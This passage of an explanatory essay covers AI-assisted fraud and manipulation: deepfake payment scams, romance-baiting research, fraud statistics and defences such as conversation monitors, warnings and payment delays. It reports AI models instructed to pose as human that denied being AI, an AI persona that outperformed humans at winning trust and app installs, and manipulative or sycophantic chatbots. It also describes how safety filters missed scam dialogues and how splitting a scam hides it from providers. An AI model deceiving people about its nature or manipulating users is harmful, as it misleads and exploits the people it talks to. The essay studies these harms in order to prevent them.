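Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, takes a view close to Heuer's. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), he calls the attack "technology-enhanced social engineering" and points out that the criminals compromised none of the company's systems. He says people have always deceived one another for gain and now use technology to do it.

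Greig is right that the target was a person, but Magruder's principle fits the case awkwardly. The employee had begun to suspect a fraud, so the criminals had to change his mind, which is supposed to be harder than reinforcing a belief. They may well have relied on a stronger expectation, that a meeting full of familiar colleagues is real. But if the principle covers both reinforcing a belief and overturning it, it is little help in predicting which frauds will work.

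### When the genuine customer makes the payment

The instruction to Arup's bank came from an authorised employee, who would have passed even a perfect identity check. This is authorised payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment, for example with a stolen card.

Banks in Europe must often use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and possession of a registered phone. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that these checks remain effective against the frauds they were designed for, but that manipulation of payers is increasing. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), the fraudster issued the order in most fraudulent card payments, while manipulation of the payer was the main type of credit transfer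 fraud in nearly all the countries that supplied data.

Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, concludes that authentication can confirm who is making a payment but not whether someone is deceiving them. It also reports that credit transfers with strong authentication can have higher fraud rates than those without it. This is probably because banks apply strong authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, not because authentication causes fraud.

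Not all authorised payment fraud is psychological exploitation. The clerk authorised her payment, but the thief deceived her almost entirely by forgery. The payment passes her bank's identity check because she is the real customer, and the impostor is the person who called her. Checking the caller's identity by calling the director back would expose the thief, but the bank doesn't make that call.

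Sometimes the victim helps to deceive the bank. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. In 42% of the cases, victims gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. One victim supplied fabricated documents to justify a payment. In that case the psychological exploitation led to the forgery, whereas the forgery usually comes first.

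The review covered only frauds that had succeeded, so the 42% doesn't estimate how often customers mislead their banks in general. It does suggest that asking customers about a payment has limits when they want it to go through. An identity check can still expose this kind of fraud by accident. At one firm, a login from a new device looked like a criminal taking over an account, and the investigation uncovered a romance fraud.

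### Inside the romance-scam business

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how the layers fit together. It examines romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The scam is also called "pig butchering", a term the researchers avoid because it dehumanises victims.

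Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed 145 scam insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived human trafficking, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Crime syndicates hold many of the workers in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia and threaten them with violence if they miss quotas.

The insiders described a strict division of labour in three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. Low-level workers make the first contact and build trust, then pass the conversation to senior staff, who extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building, though the press and the paper's abstract tend to present this as a figure for the whole industry.

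Workers look for targets who have money and are susceptible to manipulation, for example because they are lonely or ready to reply. They collect details of each target's job, family, hobbies and daily routine, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who keep expressing doubts. This selection makes the exploitation easier before anyone writes a flattering message.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the interviews. All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. At least 75% also reported brief video calls with swapped faces, which meets the researchers' threshold for a routine practice. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as one worker using a language model to chat with several victims at once. None reported that AI ran the whole trust-building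 stage or the whole scam.

The table breaks the scam into smaller steps to show where each layer is used. The last column lists checks that could be used to intervene, some of which have not been tested in this setting.

| Stage | What is forged | What is exploited | Which check could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First contact** | A profile set up with a bought identity | Loneliness, curiosity or politeness | The platform's identity check, or a reverse image search |
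| **Trust-building** | A name, career and life story | The wish for company and for someone who listens | Few checks on single messages; software that follows the whole conversation might help |
| **Video call** | A swapped face | The habit of believing what one sees | A deepfake detector, or an unexpected request to move |
| **First investment** | A trading website and its profits | Trust in a partner who seems good with money | A search of a regulator's register of authorised firms |
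| **Larger payments** | More profits, and sometimes a cover story for the bank | Fear of missing out, and hopes of a shared future | The bank's questions; its check on the customer's identity passes |
| **Attempted withdrawal** | Fees, frozen accounts or "system errors" | The hope of getting the money back | The same register, but only to prevent further losses |

The scam includes some real payments. Senior staff often let victims withdraw some of their early "profits". A cautious victim who tests the website this way receives real money and is falsely reassured.

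### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and pretended to be human. After seven days, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

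Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. About 46% of them (presumably ten people) installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18% (presumably four) installed the one that the human recommended. Average trust was also higher for the AI, at 3.78 on a five-point scale compared with 3.31 for the human, according to the original WIRED report on the study, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance.

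The difference in installations is less certain because the same 22 people received both requests, and the paper reports how many complied with each partner but not how many complied with both. If everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, then six people obeyed only the AI and none obeyed only the human. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But if one person obeyed only the human, the figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

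The human partners were university staff who received six hours of training over two days and took part as one of their regular duties. They were not scammers, although Prada (2026) calls them human scammers in the VICE article *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, and Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and may perform better. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI outperforms professional criminals.

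The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some people who wouldn't bother with a game might try an app as a favour to the friend who had worked on it. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. Having the partners swap apps for half of the participants would have made the comparison fair while keeping the requests different.

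Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to real fraud. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Participants had agreed to keep chatting, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave people more reason to trust them than a stranger who sends a "wrong number" text. On the other hand, real scammers have longer than a week and choose their victims.

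Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. Their comments about its kindness and attention suggest they may have preferred it, but the researchers had also designed it to restart the conversation after a long silence, which may have drawn extra replies. Only one person realized without being told that a partner was artificial. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this mostly to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues that people had overlooked or explained away.

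In the trial, the AI's false human identity was a forgery, and its warm, attentive conversation built trust. The results can't show how much of that trust depended on the forgery, because no participants talked to the same AI knowing what it was. The loyalty some people feel towards companion apps suggests that a good deal of the trust might have remained if participants had known they were talking to an AI.

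### Filters, and Anthropic's reply

The researchers then tested whether safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google would detect such conversations. They generated 250 week-long dialogues covering first contact and trust-building, and ran them through the filters. In the abstract, they report that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues. The filters did flag some, up to 18.8% for OpenAI's tool, but the researchers judged every flag a mistake. In one example, the tool classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

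Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of dialogues about fake tax demands and 75.6% of those about online shopping scams. Tax scams are easier to flag than romance scams because they contain threats, while the early messages in a romance scam are friendly and would be harmless in another setting. The OpenAI and Google tools also missed every tax and shopping scam because they mainly detect toxic language, so their failure on romance scams is weak evidence about what a filter designed to find fraud could do. The dialogues were also synthetic, although human experts reviewed 40% of them.

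In 2025 the researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had been instructed to appear human whether they were AIs, and none admitted it in any run. Greenberg reports that in newer tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner said that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When the questioner simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did.

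Anthropic told Greenberg that it prohibits scams and the impersonation of humans, and that the study "does not reflect the current state of our safeguards". The model in the trial is no longer available. The company has since introduced new fraud detection and a test for romance scams. It says Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the test's simulated conversations. OpenAI and Google did not respond to Greenberg.

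The researchers replied that the 97% probably refers to complete scams, including the request for money, whereas they had studied the relationship-building, which is much less conspicuous. They added that their newer impersonation tests used Anthropic's latest model.

Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. A model might refuse to promote a fake investment but still spend a month befriending someone under a false name. One of the researchers, Yisroel Mirsky, argues that criminals could exploit this by having AI build trust and a person take over to ask for money. The AI company would then see only the friendly conversation. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how its model responds when a test conversation stops before any mention of money.

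Criminals may have little reason to switch to AI yet. Insiders told the researchers that forced labour still costs less than paying for AI models, and Greenberg reports that syndicates also collect ransoms for some of their workers. A slow move to automation would therefore be weak evidence of whether the technology works.

### Where removing one layer would stop the fraud

Forgery and psychological exploitation can be both separate routes and layers of one attack, since a criminal can use both methods against the same person. For someone designing a defence, it matters more whether the fraud needs both or could succeed with either alone.

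Suppose a fake has an 80% chance of convincing the victim, and emotional pressure independently has an 80% chance of working. If the fraud needs both, it succeeds 64% of the time, and blocking either one stops it. If either is enough, it succeeds 96% of the time, and blocking one only reduces that to 80%. In reality the chances aren't independent, since trust makes people less critical of a fake, but the example shows why removing one layer can have different results.

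The Arup fraud seems to have needed both forgery and psychological exploitation. The face-swapped loan applications needed only forgery, and a better check alone could have stopped them. Many frauds against relatives are probably somewhere in between, because a frightened parent might send money after a text message, without hearing a cloned voice.

In romance-baiting, the effect of removing or exposing the forgery depends on when it happens. If a platform deletes the false profile before the first message, there is no scam. A reverse image search in the first week may also be enough, because the target has little invested in the relationship. Months later, the target has to weigh the same search result against their relationship with someone who has written every day. The FCA found that victims may be reluctant to accept that they are being defrauded, and that even a visit from the police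 does not always break the fraudster's influence.

By then, exposing the forgery to the victim has a different effect from removing it. A victim can dismiss a warning that the trading website is fake, but cannot pay into a website that the authorities have shut down. Even a shutdown may only delay the loss, since one trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading site costs little more than $200. Removing the exploitation is harder still, because no one else can end a victim's attachment to the fraudster, and a victim who still trusts him may follow him to the next website.

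Some romance frauds involve even less forgery. In some of the FCA's cases, the victim and the fraudster had met in person. Such a fraudster might use his own face, voice and name, and lie only about his feelings and why he needs the money.

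## Which of the two does more harm today?

Forged content has the longer record of documented harm, partly because fraud leaves bank transfers and police complaints, but that doesn't show it does more harm than exploited cognition. The main fraud statistics mix the two and don't measure what AI added. Hardly anyone counts harm to people like the widower, who has lost evenings rather than money.

### What the FBI counts

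The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), this was the first edition to detail losses from AI-related scams. The FBI report lists 22,364 such complaints with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

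| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| **Business email compromise** | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| **Fake technical support** | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| **Romance and confidence fraud** | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| **Impersonating officials** | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

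The accounts clerk's case would probably count as business email compromise, which despite its name includes fraud by phone and video call. Cloning the voice of a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known AI scam, falls under confidence fraud. Victims of distress scams reported losing a little over $5 million.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, which can cause errors in both directions. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" might mention AI even if the fraudster used none. A victim of a romance-baiting gang may not know that the gang used AI, although all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily.

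Total investment losses are much larger than AI-related ones, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, since scams that used no AI would produce the same gap.

Even a perfect label would show only that criminals used AI, not how much less they would have stolen without it. A gang that translates its messages with ChatGPT might otherwise have hired a translator. The label also covers both routes to deception. The FBI's examples include cloned voices and videos of celebrities, as well as software that helps a scammer hold thousands of different conversations.

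Money is also a poor measure of some harms. In 2025, more than 11,000 people under 20 reported sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. They lost $1.3 million in total, or about $115 each, which measures almost none of what they went through. Not all of these cases involved AI, but a forged intimate image could do the same kind of damage without costing the victim any money.

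### What British banks count

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, divides payment fraud by who authorised the payment. The half-year figures come from LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

| | 2025 | Change from 2024 | First half of 2026 | Change from first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised: the criminal makes the payment** | £703.4 million | −5% | £343.5 million | −2% |
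| **Authorised: the account holder makes it** | £576.4 million | +19% | £316 million | +22% |

These are gross losses, so they include money that banks later recovered or refunded. The 4.06 million cases in 2025 are cards and accounts, not people, and exclude failed attempts.

The division between authorised and unauthorised fraud does not match the two routes. The clerk's payment counts as authorised despite the forgery, and some unauthorised fraud begins with criminals manipulating people into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect their cards. The categories also do not separate fraud that involved AI from fraud that did not.

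UK Finance also splits authorised fraud into two categories that are more useful here. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay someone genuine, but a criminal diverts the money, as happened to the clerk. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money goes to the intended recipient, who does not provide the promised goods, investment or relationship.

Redirection accounted for about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of authorised losses, down from over half in 2020. Impersonation of chief executives, the category closest to the clerk's case, cost £5.6 million. Malicious payee losses rose 35% in a year to £437 million.

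Losses from redirection fell. They should have risen if cheap voice clones were widely defeating existing checks, because redirection usually requires the criminal to impersonate a particular person. The share of authorised losses from frauds that began by phone or text also fell, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the share with no known starting point rose from 4% to 24%.

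UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education for the fall in redirection. One tool is confirmation of payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the account. It may expose a diverted invoice, but it won't stop a payment to a fraudulent investment firm if the customer enters the name on the firm's account. Criminals may therefore have moved to frauds that the check doesn't catch.

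The growth in malicious payee fraud doesn't measure exploited cognition, though. Purchase scams made up 71% of all authorised cases in 2025, and many need only an advertisement for a cheap phone that doesn't exist. Investment fraud often includes forged material. Victims of investment and romance fraud can also take years to realise they were deceived, and UK Finance records a loss only once someone confirms the fraud, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from earlier years.

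### Manipulation outside the laboratory

No official body publishes a comparable total for manipulation by AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that its effects are well documented in experiments, but that there is limited evidence that it is widespread or especially effective in the real world. They give several reasons why laboratory results might not apply there. AI makes persuasive content cheap to produce, but getting people to see it still costs money. People outside a laboratory also hear competing views, and they may be harder to persuade when a decision has real consequences for them.

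These reasons apply well to a political campaign and much less well to a companion app. The widower opens the app himself every evening, so it doesn't need to find a way to reach him. Nobody in the conversation argues for going to dinner. Staying in for one night also hardly seems like a high-stakes decision, though staying in every night for a year would be.

The evidence from products in real use is thin. De Freitas and colleagues found that five commercial companion apps replied manipulatively to goodbyes, but they used a simulated user. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached a huge number of real users, and the company withdrew it without publishing an estimate of how many it had harmed. In the experiment where an AI raised money for Save the Children, the payments were real, but they were small and came from recruited participants.

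### Are the fears overblown?

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) that adaptive conversation is more dangerous than fake media. A fake video is the same for every viewer, but a conversational system can pursue a goal by making an argument, reading the person's reaction and adjusting its next argument.

Later experiments support part of this, since AI shifted political opinions more in conversation than through a written message. But supplying many claims seems to have mattered more than adapting to the listener.

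Romance-baiting is better evidence for Rosenberg's concern, because its workers adapt to their victims over weeks or months. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and describes these scams as long-term psychological manipulation. But people still run most of the conversations, so the losses show how much harm patient, adaptive deception can do without measuring AI's share of it.

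Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier take the opposite view in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), where they call fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. They consider three ways AI might make misinformation worse:

- **Quantity.** More misinformation need not mean that people consume more of it, because demand limits consumption more than supply does.
- **Quality.** People who spread misinformation could already make it look convincing, and often don't need to.
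- **Personalisation.** There was little evidence that tailoring political messages made them much more persuasive.

The argument about personalisation has held up well for political messages in the large experiments of 2025. The argument about demand also fits the Facebook vaccine study, where stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reached few people. It is less reassuring about chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to them, and someone who would never seek out misinformation may still ask a chatbot for advice. The article was about misinformation and public opinion, so it does not show how much AI helps thieves.

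In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined forgeries from real elections. About half of the 78 had no deceptive purpose. For the rest, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or someone skilled with Photoshop. It would usually have been no more than a few hundred dollars, so older methods would often have worked as well.

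A few hundred dollars is trivial for a video meant to reach a million voters, but it matters far more to a criminal who needs a different voice for each family. At $300 per fake, a thousand attempts would cost $300,000, while the cloning service that Barrington and colleagues tested starts at $5 a month. So the argument may be right about elections but wrong about fraud. Still, redirection losses in Britain have fallen, and there is no sign yet that cheap cloning has changed the totals.

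Their sample also includes only fakes that someone noticed, and the tools have improved since 2024. Kapoor was one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the report's caution about real-world manipulation is not entirely independent of theirs, although more than 100 experts worked on it.

### Harm that nobody reports

A forgery leaves something researchers can count, such as a recording, a file or an invoice. Victims of fraud also tend to find out eventually, because the money is gone. The clerk will learn about the cloned voice when the real director asks about the payment, even if the clone was perfect.

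The widower may never find out that he was harmed. No one will ask him about the dinner he missed, and he cannot know how the evening would have gone. The company has the messages, but they contain no false statements for an auditor to count. Even if he came to regret the past year, he might blame his own shyness.

Reports of manipulation will therefore be rarer than reports of forgery even if the two do equal harm. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chatbot has manipulated 10,000 users into harmful decisions and that it has manipulated none, and then learns that nobody has complained.

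| Chance that a victim notices and complains | Complaints expected from 10,000 victims | Probability of widespread harm after hearing none |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 1,000 | practically 0% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 1 | about 27% |
| **None** | 0 | 50% |

The less likely victims are to notice manipulation, the weaker their silence is as evidence against it. But silence never raises the probability above the initial 50%. Anyone who believes hidden manipulation is common needs other evidence, such as an experiment that compares an app's users with similar people who don't use it.

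Forgery has a milder version of the same problem. People notice that they have lost money but may not notice that the voice was artificial, and a bank may not learn for months that an impostor used a swapped face to open an account. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts, but the report does not estimate how many succeed.

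### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Forgery also harms people who never see a fake, because it makes genuine recordings easier to deny. This gives the guilty an advantage that legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw made-up responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won a politician more support than apologising or saying nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

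A false warning from someone else may be more effective than a politician's own denial. Clark and Lewandowsky's false deepfake warning weakened the effect of a genuine confession video. The warning looked like a neutral notice, whereas a politician has an obvious motive to deny a scandal. But one experiment used real politicians and the other an invented official, so the source of the claim may not explain the whole difference.

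Video may also offer less protection than it did when Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments, because convincing fakes are now much easier to make. On Fallis's account of evidence, viewers who know this have good reason to trust recordings less, and their caution benefits guilty politicians.

It is less clear whether fakes damage trust more widely. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), 2,005 people in the UK watched versions of the fake Obama video voiced by Jordan Peele. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians' false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

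These experiments do not show how often people get away with denying genuine evidence. Researchers could at least collect the denials, since a politician has to make them in public, but they would still need to establish which disputed recordings were real.

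## What protects people where authenticity checks cannot?

The widower's companion app passes every authenticity check, so protecting him requires examining something other than where the content came from. That could be the conversation, what the app's maker gains from it, how he listens, or what he does afterwards.

### Reading the whole conversation

A romance-baiting scammer asks about the target's day, remembers the name of their dog and sends a photo of lunch. Real friends send the same messages, so software that checks each message separately finds nothing wrong. This is largely why safety filters missed the scam dialogues. Gressel and colleagues propose tracking how a conversation develops instead, looking for patterns such as unusually fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn towards money.

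Protecting people where authenticity checks cannot requires someone to see the whole pattern of a scam. Scammers move promising targets from the dating site or social network to an encrypted app, partly to escape the first platform's safeguards. The dating site then sees the flirtation and the bank sees the payment, but neither sees how one led to the other.

Developers can also test chatbots for manipulation before releasing them. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 simulated conversations, used an AI judge to look for 15 manipulation strategies, and found large differences between models. But another model played the users, and the paper acknowledges that judging covert manipulation is partly subjective. This kind of judge also counts attempts at manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict whether manipulation succeeds.

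False alarms are a problem for live monitors. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one that checks each reply as a person chats. Each participant received 28 replies, ten of which the researchers had scripted to include a tactic such as flattery or a slanted description of a hotel. The monitor missed about one in eight of the scripted replies and raised an alert on about a quarter of the others. If it did equally well in ordinary use, where perhaps 1 reply in 100 is manipulative, it would give about 9 correct alerts and more than 240 false ones per 1,000 replies.

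Monitoring also reduces privacy. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The researchers chose an openly available model so that a later version could run on the user's own device, but in the trial the model ran on their server. To detect how the widower's evenings had changed since the spring, a monitor would need to keep months of his conversations, or at least a summary of them. Letting the companion's maker do the monitoring would expose less, because it already holds those messages, but the company profits when he stays home.

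### Changing the incentives

Companies could try to avoid training models to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues found that training a small model on users' ratings taught it to exploit gullible users, and such training may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Developers could give these ratings less weight, or ask users a month later whether the advice turned out well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests models that, before agreeing with people, ask questions to help them think through a situation.

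But the incentive would remain even if companies removed the thumbs-up button. Paid raters may like flattery too, and a company that never trains on engagement can still choose between two versions of a chatbot by seeing which one keeps people talking.

Limits on memory would address the widower's problem more directly. The app can mention his last two dinners only because it kept a record of them. It could delete such records after a few weeks, or keep them but not use them when he talks about going out. The second option is harder to check, but it would still let the app ask after his daughter by name. The evidence for either option is indirect, because the experiments in which personal information added little to persuasion did not involve people confiding in an app for months.

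A duty of loyalty would be broader, requiring the company to put the user's interests before its own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. This addresses Schneier's worry about "double agents", and it could cover tactics that no list of banned practices had anticipated. But someone would have to decide what the widower's interests are, and he may say he enjoys his evenings with the app. One solution is to ask him early on. If he says in January that he wants to see more people, an auditor can check what the app tells him in June against that aim.

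### Warning people in advance

Research summarised in *Sensed but Not Told* suggests that people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic, and that a warning can prompt them to argue back. William McGuire's inoculation theory, proposed in 1961, holds that practising against weakened counterarguments prepares people to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026). Later research found that some of this resistance extends to arguments people had not practised against.

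*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no significant additional effect. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI.

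The 48% reduction is an average of percentages, and the effect looks smaller in points. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and warnings reduced that by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter. The two averages probably weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbot argued against nearly everyone's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

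Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested several labels, including detailed ones describing how sycophantic AI behaves and affects people. The detailed labels changed what people thought of the AI, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. This may be because a chatbot that attacks someone's opinion on housing gives them something to argue against, while one that takes their side in a quarrel tells them what they already want to believe. If so, a warning might do little for the widower, whose companion sounds sympathetic.

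Longer training may help. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people played the part of a language model in training, for instance by choosing the reply that would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. At that rate, a chatbot that persuaded half of the people without the tutorial would persuade about 37% of those with it. The result only just reached statistical significance.

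### A second adviser

People have to remember a warning until they need it, but a second adviser can comment during the conversation. The adviser could be a friend, a financial adviser who earns no commission, or a piece of software, and is most useful if it has no stake in the outcome.

In the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to push ten suggestions. The adviser was an animated dog beside the chat. When the monitor detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked the user to reconsider, without recommending a choice.

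| Help that participants received | Manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| **None** | 71.7% |
| **A briefing on the tactics beforehand** | 60.0% |
| **The briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves** | 59.3% |
| **Alerts they could dismiss** | 53.7% |
| **Alerts they had to answer in writing** | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In that group, 13% chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 50% of people who had no help. But each group had only 30 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings, which lowered the average by about 12 points. The trial also gives little support to the idea that making people stop and write something protects them better than a brief interruption.

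Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Dismissible alerts changed their choices without making them flag more, so a test of how well people spot manipulation may not measure how well they resist it. Nearly a third of the alerts came at the wrong time according to the script. The table covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the alerts also put people off good advice.

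### Slowing down the payment

Monitors and warnings depend on someone recognising manipulation, but a bank can delay a payment without knowing anything about the conversation that led to it.

- **A delay** gives panic time to fade and gives the customer a chance to mention the payment to someone else. It would suit a parent who has just heard a cloned voice begging for money.
- **A second approval** means that a criminal has to deceive two people. If each would fall for one fraud in five, independently of the other, both would fall for only one in 25. But if Arup's employee had brought a colleague onto the same fake video call, their mistakes would not have been independent. The second person should therefore check the request by a separate route.
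- **Confirmation of payee**, the bank's check of the name on the account, helps with diverted invoices but not when the victim means to pay the fraudster.

None of these measures requires the bank to judge whether a customer's relationship is genuine. The evidence that they work is less direct than the evidence on warnings. UK Finance credits prevention and customer education for the fall in redirection losses, but that is the industry's own explanation, not a trial result. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which briefly blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. They also cite evidence that people get used to repeated warnings. A bank would therefore do better to delay only unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new account. This would also inconvenience fewer honest customers.

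A day's delay may do little to stop a fraudster who has written to the victim every day for months and told them how to answer the bank's questions. It doesn't help the widower, because when he stays in there is no payment to delay. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, suggest adding friction to chatbots themselves, because deception there can occur through default settings and ordinary suggestions that users no longer notice. As an illustration, the companion app could end the chat when the widower says he has been invited out. Their discussion paper reports no trial.

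### Would people still agree if they knew more?

A monitor, a duty of loyalty and a second adviser all need some standard for telling harmful influence from help. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes comparing what people believe or choose with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. He calls an AI's statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move them away from the choices they would endorse.

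The conditions are "semi-ideal" because Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well or reach the truth. Researchers could therefore approximate these conditions in an experiment by giving people the information and the time, then asking what they think. The test does not depend on whether an AI has intentions, or on an official who decides what is true. It also counts some well-meant behavior as deception. If people who knew about a vaccine's side effects would be more worried, an AI that hides those effects to reassure them fails the test, even if the vaccine is safe.

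This standard works well on the investment fund. The chatbot's five good facts moved the customer from 50% to 97%, while all ten facts would have left her at 50%. The chatbot therefore deceived her by this standard, even though everything it said was true.

The widower is a harder case. Suppose someone gives him a record of all his past dinners, tells him how the app responds whenever he mentions going out, and lets him think for a week. If he concludes that he should have gone to dinner, the remark that kept him at home was manipulative, whatever the company intended. But he might reasonably endorse staying in on any single evening and still regret the whole year, so the test has to cover the pattern as well as the remark. After a year, he might also have lost interest in seeing people and endorse the pattern. The app would then pass the test because its influence had worked so thoroughly.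 Asking him about his aims before he started using the app would partly avoid this problem.

Tarsney's test also doesn't depend on how the influence works. If the app used guilt to get the widower to go to a dinner, and he would endorse going on reflection, this would not be manipulation under the test, but Akbulut and colleagues would still see process harm. Tarsney accepts this because he thinks the result matters more than whether the influence bypassed deliberation.

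Evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so Tarsney proposes automating it with "defensive systems", AI models trained to spot misleading statements. These systems would add missing context to what other AIs write and track which models and organisations often mislead people. In the fund example, such a system could supply the five bad facts. In the widower's case, it could mention dinners he had enjoyed, but only if it had access to the same private history as the app.

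He would support these systems with "extreme transparency", under which AI-generated content would carry a record of the model that wrote it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing a political chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. But a rule requiring prompts to be disclosed would not reveal aims that a model learned in training. It would also be hard to enforce if powerful models were widely available, because users could leave out the record.

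Tarsney expects defensive systems to have a natural advantage, because it should be easier to lead people towards beliefs they would endorse than away from them. The experiment by Costello and colleagues supports this only in part. Debunking conspiracy theories had a clear advantage over promoting them only when the model had to be accurate, and a manipulator has no reason to require accuracy.

### Teachers, therapists and doctors

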